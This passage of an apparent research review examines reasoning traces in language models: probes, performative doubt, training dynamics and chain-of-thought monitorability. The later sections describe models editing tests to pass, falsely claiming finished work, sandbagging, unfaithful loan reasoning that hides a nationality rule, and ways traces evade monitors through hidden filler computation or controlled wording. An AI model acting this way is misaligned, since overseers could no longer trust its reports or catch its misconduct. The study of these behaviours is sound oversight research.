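The probe can supply the answer only because there are four options. For open-ended problems, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) trained probes to recognise whether the model had no answer, a temporary one or its final one. They labelled the training data by making the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning. When a probe detected a final answer, they stopped the reasoning and had the model state it.

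The probes were trained on MATH500, where stopping at their first signal saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, which the probes had not been trained on, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Probes can use a model's activations to identify a good deal of text it doesn't need for its answer, but the savings are smaller when the question isn't multiple choice.

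### Backtracking and internal confidence

If a model wrote "wait, let me reconsider" after settling on an answer, the doubt it expressed would be performative. To find out how often this happens, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps where a trace backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish, which included 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux.

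These confident traces had 2.0 such steps per hundred, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. Expressions of doubt therefore tend to appear on questions where the model is internally unsure. But the confident traces still contained them at about half the rate of the rest, so the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence is too strong.

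It is less clear whether a particular "wait" coincides with a change in the model's confidence. The team counted a shift whenever the probability of the probe's top answer changed by 20% between steps, and looked for expressions of doubt within ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as otherwise. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent. The results also changed substantially with other window lengths and thresholds. So the evidence links expressions of doubt to uncertainty about the question as a whole, but it doesn't show that each one coincides with a shift in the model's confidence.

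### A guess or a commitment

An answer that a probe can read from a model's activations early in its reasoning can still change. When R1 worked on a question about the output of a Python 3 print statement, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the difference between the versions came up in the trace, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. The reasoning after the probe first reached 90% was not padding, because R1 would have given the earlier answer if it had stopped there.

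*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes decoding an answer from the model's commitment to it. It counts a model as committed only when the answer it gives when forced to stop reasoning is correct, and stays correct at every later cutoff. In its arithmetic experiments, models usually committed only near the end of the trace.

Scalena and colleagues also found temporary answers, in which the models had an average confidence of 0.69. In most traces, though, one sentence caused a sharp jump to the final answer. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 reached the jump to its final answer after 13–23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

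The position of the jump depended more on the model than on the task's difficulty. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' results, but the two findings may be compatible because Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could solve without a trace. Performative reasoning is most likely on those easy questions.

To test whether the text after the jump mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in it. GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 95% of cases. When they instead altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61%. The comparison is biased toward their conclusion, because the model still had an intact derivation in the first condition but only a damaged one in the second. The researchers also warn that the later text may have uses that a forced answer doesn't reveal.

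When a task has many dependent steps, a probe may not be able to read the answer from the model's activations early in the reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on several tasks. In one, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted through the sequence, and passed 90% only after the last count. The prompt contained the whole sequence, so the model could have had the answer from the start if it were able to compute it in one pass. We would expect this result if the model computes the answer by writing out the trace. On easier tasks, Xu and colleagues did find early signals of the answer, but they describe these as a rough impression, not a plan for the reasoning.

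### Reading the next word instead of the answer

Before a model writes "B", its activations must contain the information it needs to produce that letter. A probe may detect this information and appear to have found the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the upcoming letter from the final answer by testing probes just before a trace named a candidate that the model would later reject.

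In puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved, a probe for the next candidate was right 97% of the time at these points. A probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer and 86% one token before it.

They found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its thinking mode on, using an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues'. The probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option the trace would mention. Even before the trace had mentioned any option letter, the probe beat its baseline for predicting the final answer by 40 percentage points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't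 simply solving the questions itself.

This supports Boppana and colleagues' result on multiple-choice questions. The puzzle and MMLU experiments differed in the model, probe and positions tested as well as the task, so it's unclear why their results differ. An attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes did not train properly.

The logit lens has a similar weakness, because it turns activations into a prediction of the next token. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it at the end of each reasoning step in nine models. The study checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether the text had already stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% to 92% across models and tests. However, the next token at the end of a step is rarely the final answer, so a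 low probability doesn't mean the model lacks the answer.

### Multiple choice makes decoding easier

On a four-option question, a probe can partly read a model's answer as soon as the model slightly prefers one option. The model may prefer that option because it looks familiar, without having worked anything out. An open-ended problem whose answer is 1,692 gives the model no options to recognise. Xu and colleagues had to turn mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions to probe for their final answers. The early answers that probes find on MMLU are therefore weak evidence about the long traces that models trained with reinforcement learning produce on mathematics problems.

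### Whether the model uses the answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained probes on activations from just before the reasoning, using questions with two possible answers. The probes predicted the answers well on three of four tasks. They did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning improved accuracy most.

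The team then shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction while it wrote. This often changed the answer, and more often than an equal shift in a random direction did. Sometimes the model wrote a false claim that supported its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the team shifted the activations at every token, including those of the final answer, so some of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards one answer at the end.

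These models had not been trained to reason at length. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with reasoning models deciding whether to call a software tool. The decision was sometimes readable from the activations before the first reasoning token, and steering reversed it in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The reasoning that followed often justified the reversed decision. So early internal preferences can influence what reasoning models do, at least for simple choices.

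### The deep-thinking ratio

Probes show when an answer becomes readable, but not how much computation goes into each token. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, tried to measure this from how late in the stack of layers the model settles on its next token:

1. At each layer, the logit lens gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. The researchers compare these probabilities with the last layer's, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.
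3. The token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less.
4. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the stack, the token counts as a deep-thinking token.

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens that meet this condition. Suppose a model with 36 layers has just written "1410 + 282 =", only two next tokens are plausible, and the last layer gives the right one a probability of 95%. A layer that gives it 5% has a divergence of 0.71 from the last layer, so the token has not settled. A layer that gives it 60% has a divergence of 0.14. If the divergence first falls to 0.5 or less at layer 31 or later, the token counts as a deep-thinking token.

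In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after "+" or "=" settled late. Chen and colleagues then tested eight model settings on four mathematics and science benchmarks, with 25 responses per question. They sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with the groups' average accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark. The average correlation between response length and accuracy was −0.594, but at GPT-OSS-120B's lowest reasoning effort, longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks.

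Correlations across five group averages are usually much stronger than those across single responses. Question difficulty probably explains part of the result for length. The correlation also depends on the distance measure. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, it was 0.87 with Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.70 with the related Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The ratio may still help to choose between attempts at the same question. Chen and colleagues generated 48 attempts at each question, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. For two models on the four benchmarks, this did at least as well as a vote over all 48, and up to 3.4 points better, with about half the computation. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each attempt, which worked as well as using the whole response. Fifty tokens can't show how much useful reasoning a response of several thousand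 tokens will contain, so the ratio may instead reflect something about how the attempt begins.

A higher ratio doesn't mean that a response contains more computation overall. For one AIME problem, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a correct response of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%, or about 700 deep-thinking tokens, and a wrong response of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850. Raising the model's reasoning effort lowered the ratio but improved accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher effort the model spreads its computation over more tokens, doing less on each.

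Late settling also doesn't show that a token's computation is useful. A model's prediction may change in the last layers only from one phrasing of an idea to another. And a token that settles early can still matter, because the deep-thinking ratio measures only how the model predicts the next token. A row of dots is easy to predict, yet Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results in the activations at such dots. The ratio could miss that computation and make the dots look like padding.

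## Whether answers come to depend more on reasoning during training

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more accurate without making its answers depend more on its reasoning. Yu and colleagues followed a small model through training on 40 kinds of puzzle, and on 19 of them its answers came to depend less on its reasoning. In another model they tested, however, answers depended more on the reasoning in tasks where the reasoning was longer, which counts against the idea that length is mostly padding.

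### Following one model through training

Most experiments that cut, alter or probe reasoning traces use finished models. They measure how much the answers depend on the traces at the end of training, but a model may have depended on its reasoning just as much before reinforcement learning began. Comparing two finished models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because they usually differ in several ways.

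In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared how much different models' answers depend on their reasoning. They replaced each model's reasoning with random reasoning to see whether accuracy dropped, and separately added a misleading hint to the question. They considered a model's behaviour on a task ideal if the reasoning affected the answer and the hint did not. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, was ideal on five of six tasks. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned by imitating R1's traces, was ideal on three. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, but so may the models' different training data.

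A cleaner method is to save copies of one model during training and run the same test on each. The copies share their starting weights and training data, so a consistent change between them must come from the training.

### Measuring dependence

Yu and colleagues measure the causal importance of a trace by cutting it after each token and forcing an answer:

causal importance = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*pₖ*, *p_T*)

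*T* is the number of tokens in the trace. *pₖ* is the probability of the model's own final answer after the first *k* tokens, and *p_T* is its probability after the full trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions, each with two outcomes, the final answer and anything else.

If the probability of the final answer is 0.9 throughout the trace, every term is zero and so is the score. Suppose instead that it stays at 0.1 until the last token and then jumps to 0.9. The average of the distributions before and after the jump gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each distribution alone has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.53 bits, and a long trace of this kind scores close to that. If the jump comes halfway through, the score is about 0.27.

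A high score doesn't show that the words matter, because a row of dots could also score well if the model used it for hidden computation.

Sufficiency measures whether the words in a trace are enough to reach an answer without the question. GPT-4o-mini follows the trace, with its stated answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A vague plan such as "check each row and fill in the gaps" scores 0, because nobody could carry it out without seeing the puzzle. A string of dots would also score 0, even if it helped the model reach its answer. Results were almost the same when GPT-4.1-mini did the checking.

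### Forty kinds of puzzle

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The 40 tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program can score, such as small sudokus, ciphers and matrix operations. Yu and colleagues trained the model on each task separately with GRPO, using 20,000 examples and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

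Training did not consistently raise or lower either measure across the 40 tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Tasks that began with low scores tended to end with low scores. The correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy improved by less. On one geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the point where two lines meet. On a task that required applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a list of the operations, leaving out the grids they produce.

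The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended training with low scores for both sufficiency and causal importance on most tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter version, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks.

Yu and colleagues also trained on the hardest level of MATH problems. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, so a 50-point gain isn't a strict boundary.

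Their example of an improved trace from this run contains a serious mistake. The problem asks for the area of a square region, but the trace describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which happens to have the correct area, 4.5. Another model that followed those steps would reach the same answer, so a trace can be sufficient without being valid.

### Longer traces went with more dependence

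For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues found that trace length correlated with causal importance (0.70) and sufficiency (0.59). They report this result in an appendix and elsewhere describe it as a correlation with growth in length.

If models mainly lengthened their traces by continuing after they had the answer, the correlation with causal importance should be negative. For example, if the probability of the answer stays at 0.1 for 100 tokens, jumps to 0.9, and the trace ends, the score is about 0.53. If the model adds 900 tokens of padding after the jump, the score falls to 0.05, because the probability no longer changes over most of the trace. The positive correlation suggests this kind of padding was not the main source of length in these experiments.

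The measure would miss padding that comes before the useful part. If a trace had 900 padding tokens followed by 100 useful tokens, the probability could stay at 0.1 almost to the end, and the trace would still score 0.53.

Very short traces probably account for some of the correlation. On one logic puzzle, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters ended training with a trace that read "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from the prompt. A trace like that can't influence the answer much, so its score is almost bound to be low. The correlation may partly reflect the difference between some reasoning and none, rather than between long and longer reasoning. Tasks with more steps could also require longer traces and more dependence on them, so the correlation doesn't show that lengthening the trace on a given task makes the answer depend on it more.

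Even so, the reasoning shrank on some of the tasks where the model didn't need it. The pattern was similar when Yu and colleagues switched to Dr. GRPO, the algorithm without the length bias, on five tasks. The traces were about as uninformative as before, so the bias is unlikely to be the cause.

A related experiment suggests the opposite, though only indirectly. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different limits on response length. They scored its monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can tell from the trace that a misleading hint swayed the answer. Raising the limit from 4,096 tokens to 8,192 lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29. The score doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the trace, and as it rose during training, the model's attention while answering usually shifted away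 from the reasoning and toward the question.

### Training with no reasoning at all

A model that has learned to reason first is in an unfamiliar situation when it is forced to answer immediately. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second set of models that always answered immediately, keeping the other settings the same.

On tasks where the reasoning models ended below 0.15 on both measures, the models without reasoning were about 5 points more accurate on average. The traces therefore generally brought no benefit on these tasks, either through their words or through the extra positions. On the other tasks, the reasoning models were 18 points more accurate.

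Two other studies found tasks where reasoning helped little, if at all. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that reads several candidate solutions to a problem and gives a final answer. During reinforcement learning its reasoning quickly shrank, often to similar placeholder text, and a version trained without reasoning was only slightly less accurate. The candidate solutions already contained most of the necessary work. *OraclePhys* (2026) compares training with and without reasoning on structural mechanics. The model scored 70.7% with reasoning and 76.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 150 questions. The reasoning model was also at a disadvantage, because the extra fine-tuning it needed to reason had lowered its score by about 7 points.

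Results on hard mathematics were very different. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. With it off, the prompt supplies an empty reasoning block, but the model can still write its working in the response. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 43% during training. Its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the average number of words and phrases such as "wait" in them rose from 1.3 to 13.

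With thinking mode on, the original model already reasoned this way and scored 74%. Zhu and colleagues therefore suspected that reinforcement learning had reactivated an existing behavior. To test this, they identified a small part of the activations that distinguishes thinking mode on from thinking mode off. When they replaced that part in the trained model with the original model's values, 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared.

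GRPO's usual length bias can't easily explain the growth, because Zhu and colleagues averaged the loss over tokens instead of dividing by each response's length. They found that, among responses to the same question, the updates favoured those that resembled thinking mode. On problems this hard, longer working apparently earned more reward, so the model wrote it even without a reasoning block. Yu and colleagues' second set of models couldn't do this, because their prompt led straight to the answer.

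### A study that reports stronger dependence

Fu and colleagues also followed two versions of Qwen2.5-3B through 2,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning consistently strengthens the causal role of reasoning. In the instruction-tuned version, the number of tasks with ideal behaviour rose from one to four out of six.

That number rose only because the misleading hint stopped having a significant effect on three of the six tasks. Random reasoning had already lowered accuracy significantly on all six before training. The table shows the drop as a percentage of the largest possible drop.

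| Model and tasks | Before training | After 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, arithmetic | 27% | 89% |
| Base model, MATH500 | 79% | 88% |
| Base model, logic | 38% | 41% |
| Instruction-tuned model, arithmetic | 71% | 83% |
| Instruction-tuned model, MATH500 | 90% | 73% |
| Instruction-tuned model, logic | 45% | 38% |

The instruction-tuned model came to depend more on its reasoning in arithmetic and less in the other tasks. Its average over the six tasks fell from 61% to 59%. This fits Yu and colleagues' mixed results, which also came from instruction-tuned models. The training also made the model harder to mislead with a hint, but this is different from depending more on its reasoning.

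The base model's answers did come to depend much more on its reasoning in arithmetic. Most of the increase came from addition, where the figure rose from 5% to 98%. Before training, the misleading hint had affected nearly all of its addition answers. A base model has little practice in following instructions, so part of the change may come from learning to work through a problem before answering, which the instruction-tuned model could already do.

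### Vestigial reasoning and the loan task

Vestigial reasoning, which the model doesn't need, may survive because the reward applies to the whole response. The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (April 2025) describes how this could happen. At first, responses that spell out the right reasoning succeed more often, so training reinforces them. Later the model learns to find the answer in a single forward pass. Responses with and without the reasoning then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor removing the text.

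The main example is *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B to assess loan applications from invented people. The reward followed a hidden rule of approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The model had to write its reasoning before its recommendation. After training, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. When two applications differed only in nationality, the model called a shortfall of $1,090 a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

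For the blog post, Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation immediately. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt, and 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Arditi concludes that the model can mostly reach its recommendation without a reasoning trace, and attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format. The higher score with the second prompt partly supports this explanation, since only the instructions had changed.

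However, about half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score about 50%. When the model answered immediately, it kept only 48% to 63% of the accuracy it had gained over guessing.

The model may instead lose accuracy because it normally bases its decision on its reasoning. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model make a new recommendation following the old reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Apparently, nationality slants the model's description of the applicant, and the model then bases its recommendation mostly on that description. When they kept only the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, 37% stayed the same, so the first half alone doesn't usually determine the outcome.

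These explanations are compatible. A reader of the original experiment suggested that the model's decision depends only on the nationality, and that the model then uses the reasons it writes as a record of that decision. If so, the model could learn to answer without the trace, but the trace still affects its answers. That makes "vestigial" too strong a word for this example, even though the stated reasons are false.

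Another reader objected that a length penalty would probably eliminate text that has no function. The post's author agreed, but warned that a penalty would also encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer tokens. A penalty may not always be necessary, because some of the traces from Yu and colleagues' models shrank to almost nothing without one.

A model can apply the loan rule in one forward pass, but it can't work through a long proof that way. The author suggests that on such problems a model might be able to do five steps in each pass and still write out all 20. It would then need the trace as a whole but not most of its lines. This would fit the finding that many individual steps in long traces are decorative, though the loan experiment doesn't test the suggestion.

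### Two ways to increase dependence

Yu and colleagues suspected that on some tasks their models' answers did not depend on the reasoning because the models had never learned to write useful reasoning for those tasks. They chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero and collected worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini. They fine-tuned the model on these explanations, without the final answers, and then ran reinforcement learning as before. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

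| Examples used first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with larger numbers of them. So written reasoning could help on these tasks, but reinforcement learning alone had not produced a useful form of it. The equal or better accuracy of models that answered immediately therefore shows only that the reasoning the other models had developed was useless.

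The other remedy needs no examples. Yu and colleagues added either the causal importance or the sufficiency of each trace to its reward. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could make a trace more sufficient just by repeating the question in it, but sufficiency still improved when the team scored the traces with any restatement of the question removed.

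These rewards produced more explicit steps, but the steps weren't always sound. In one trace, the model calculates that either of two ways to rearrange a string of digits would take ten swaps, then concludes that the minimum is −1. A reward for causal importance could also encourage padding. If the jump from 0.1 to 0.9 came four-fifths of the way through the trace instead of one-fifth, the score would rise from 0.11 to 0.42, and a model could delay the jump by writing idle text first. Yu and colleagues don't report that this happened.

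*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports some success with a similar approach in models that search for information before they answer. Rewarding reasoning that stays faithful to the retrieved information improved faithfulness, and accuracy rose on most of the datasets. Accuracy did not rise in Yu and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the rewards there gave the model no new information about how to solve the puzzles.

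### From puzzles to large models

Yu and colleagues' results may understate how much large reasoning models depend on their traces. They trained models of at most 7 billion parameters on one kind of puzzle at a time. After 20,000 versions of the same puzzle, a model may well have learned a shortcut it can compute in one forward pass. One task, for example, is to rotate a grid of numbers, and the same angle always rearranges a grid of a given size in the same way. Competition mathematics offers fewer such shortcuts, and both measures rose there.

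By contrast, larger models depend less on a reasoning trace because they can solve more problems without one. The difficulty of the problems for a given model may therefore determine whether its dependence grows during a large training run, and developers often choose harder problems as their models improve.

None of the studies that tracked dependence or reasoning style through training used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues' limit of 1,024 tokens is also far below the tens of thousands that leading models can write. The measurement would be practical for larger models and longer traces, since it requires only saving copies of the model and forcing it to answer at a few points in each trace. Yu and colleagues used about ten points per trace when they made causal importance part of the reward.

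## What padding and filler mean for monitoring

Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to check reasoning traces for signs of misconduct. Padding can make a model's reasoning look careful or undecided when it is neither, and hidden computation leaves a monitor with nothing relevant to read. But OpenAI found that its models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer traces. Penalising length removes some reasoning that a monitor could use, though it may also make a model more likely to write down the reason that decided its answer.

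### Monitorability and faithfulness

A trace is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Monitorability is a weaker requirement, which *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model will do harm.

A faithful trace isn't always monitorable. The OpenAI team gives the example of a faithful trace in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. A trace can also be monitorable without being faithful. If a model writes "I could just change the tests", changes them, and gives a false reason for doing so, the monitor can still predict what the model will do.

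Text that contributes nothing to the answer can still help a monitor. A model may keep writing out its plan after it no longer needs to, as in vestigial reasoning, and the monitor can still read that plan. But pressure to be brief could remove such text.

### When a task forces a model to show its work

The main reason to expect useful evidence in a trace is that some tasks are too hard to do without one. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). It has three steps:

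1. The task needs more dependent steps than the model can carry out in one forward pass.
2. The model therefore has to write down intermediate results and read them back.
3. A monitor can read the same results.

An elaborate fraud, for example, takes a lot of planning, and the model would have to do much of it in writing. Brauer and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that models struggle to evade monitors on such tasks without significant help. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers preserve it and consider how their decisions affect it.

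The first step of the argument fails when misconduct is simple. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model a task it can't complete because tools or information are missing, and the monitor has to detect when the model lies about this. The model doesn't need to reason to claim falsely that the work is done. Among the tests where misconduct is directly observable, this was the only one where Guan, Wang and colleagues found traces with no evidence the monitor could use. The other misses they examined seemed to come from wrong labels.

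Better models can also reason more without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a trace when their base model predicts text better, and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what they write in their traces. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. This may already be happening, since the system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models.

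A hard task doesn't guarantee an informative trace either, because the part that matters to the monitor may be easy. In hint tests by Xiong and colleagues, scores were lower on large logic puzzles than on small ones, and lower on GPQA-Diamond than on easier science questions. A hint gives away the answer, so a model that follows it can skip the work it would otherwise have had to write out. The necessity argument therefore doesn't imply higher scores on harder tasks in these tests, though it might seem to. Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may use the hint without saying so on problems beyond its ability.

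Earlier experiments show exceptions to the other two steps. A model can do some parallel work across filler tokens without writing down any results, and Qwen3-235B learned to use "wait" as a signal that a reader would misinterpret.

### What a monitor sees in four kinds of text

Suppose a model has to make a failing program pass its tests, and could either repair the program or edit the tests. It ends up editing the tests. The monitor's problem depends on what kind of text came before the edit:

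| Text in the trace | What the monitor sees | What it might wrongly infer | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed written steps | Which test fails and which line to change | That these steps are the whole reason for the edit | Altering a step, or changing the prompt, to see whether the action changes |
| Harmless repetition | The same diagnosis four times | That the model checked its work thoroughly | Forced answers that show when the plan stopped changing |
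| Performative text | A comparison of both options after the model has settled on one | That the model is still undecided | A probe or a forced answer |
| Filler with hidden computation | Remarks unrelated to the choice | That the model isn't planning anything | Reading the activations |

Reasoning steps that a model needs to reach its answer are the most useful to a monitor, but even these can omit something that influenced the answer. In the loan experiment, the model's recommendation depended largely on its description of the applicant. The applicant's nationality slanted that description but was not mentioned in it.

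Repetition mainly makes the reasoning take longer to read. It may help a monitor catch evidence that appears several times, but it can also make a single important sentence easy to miss among thousands of tokens.

How much performative text hinders monitoring depends largely on when the monitor reads it. A monitor that reads only finished traces may lose little, since the text usually ends with the answer the model had already settled on. But a monitor that has to intervene before the model acts could wait too long, because the text still looks undecided after the model has settled on an answer. The problem seems to be worst on easy recall questions.

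Hidden computation is the most serious case, but there is little evidence of it in ordinary traces.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why monitoring fails: the trace lacks the information, the information is there but hard to understand, or the monitor misreads something clear. A better monitor can find a sentence among repetitions but can't recover a plan that isn't in the text.

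### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of Guan, Wang and colleagues' work, describes 13 evaluations of three types:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to say whether the hint influenced the model.
- **Process.** The model solves a problem that has only a few known solution methods. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and requires special relativity. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor should find one of the known methods in the trace.
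- **Outcome property.** The model's actions settle the question. If it passes the tests in an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell.

The score is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging at random half the time scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. A monitor that never flags anything also scores zero, even though it is 99% accurate when a model cheats only 1% of the time. The score can therefore be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

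Hints complicate the calculation because a model may pick the hinted option anyway. Suppose it picks that option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%, and a monitor that flags this share gets full credit. The true share may be higher. In the example that Guan, Wang and colleagues use, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, so the hint accounts for 80 of the 85. A monitor could flag only 60 of those 80, missing a quarter of the influenced answers, and still get full credit.

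The process evaluations are also lenient because they measure only how often the monitor finds a valid method. They have no clear negative cases, since a wrong answer doesn't show that the model used a wrong method.

### Longer traces were easier to monitor

Guan, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and ran the models at several levels of reasoning effort. Monitorability tended to rise with trace length. A monitor given only the trace also did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answer.

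The extra text therefore can't all have been repetition, since repetition would have given the monitor little new information. It may still have been padding in the sense of not affecting the answer, because the evaluations measure what a monitor can extract from the text, whether or not the model uses it.

OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one reasoning at low effort, and be easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computation, though, and is slightly less capable than the larger one would be if it also reasoned for longer. OpenAI calls these two drawbacks a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

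A monitor can also get more text by asking the model follow-up questions. When researchers asked a model questions such as whether it had used a hint, monitorability improved, especially at low reasoning effort. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning trace the model wrote before it replied, and the reply alone helped less.

The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from two large training runs, for OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose in the first steps and then mostly held steady, although GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score dropped noticeably in the middle of training. In both runs, monitorability broadly followed the length of the traces. Guan, Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at that scale, but caution that they have only two runs.

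Results on three simpler tests did get worse during o3's training. In two of them, this was probably because the model wrote less. The third measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, which the model had almost stopped doing, so what remained to measure was mostly noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues later released a filtering method that makes the estimates more robust in such cases (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

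To check that the evaluations could detect a loss of monitorability, the team trained a model to write less informative traces. The monitorability score fell sharply, mostly because the traces became much shorter. Partway through training, the length stabilised but the score kept falling, and some traces consisted of single filler words. Someone tracking only length would have missed this later decline.

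### A longer limit made a small model harder to monitor

When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on response length during training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model became harder to monitor. The drop in its score was largest on programming questions and smallest on general ones:

| Limit during training | Mathematics | Programming | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
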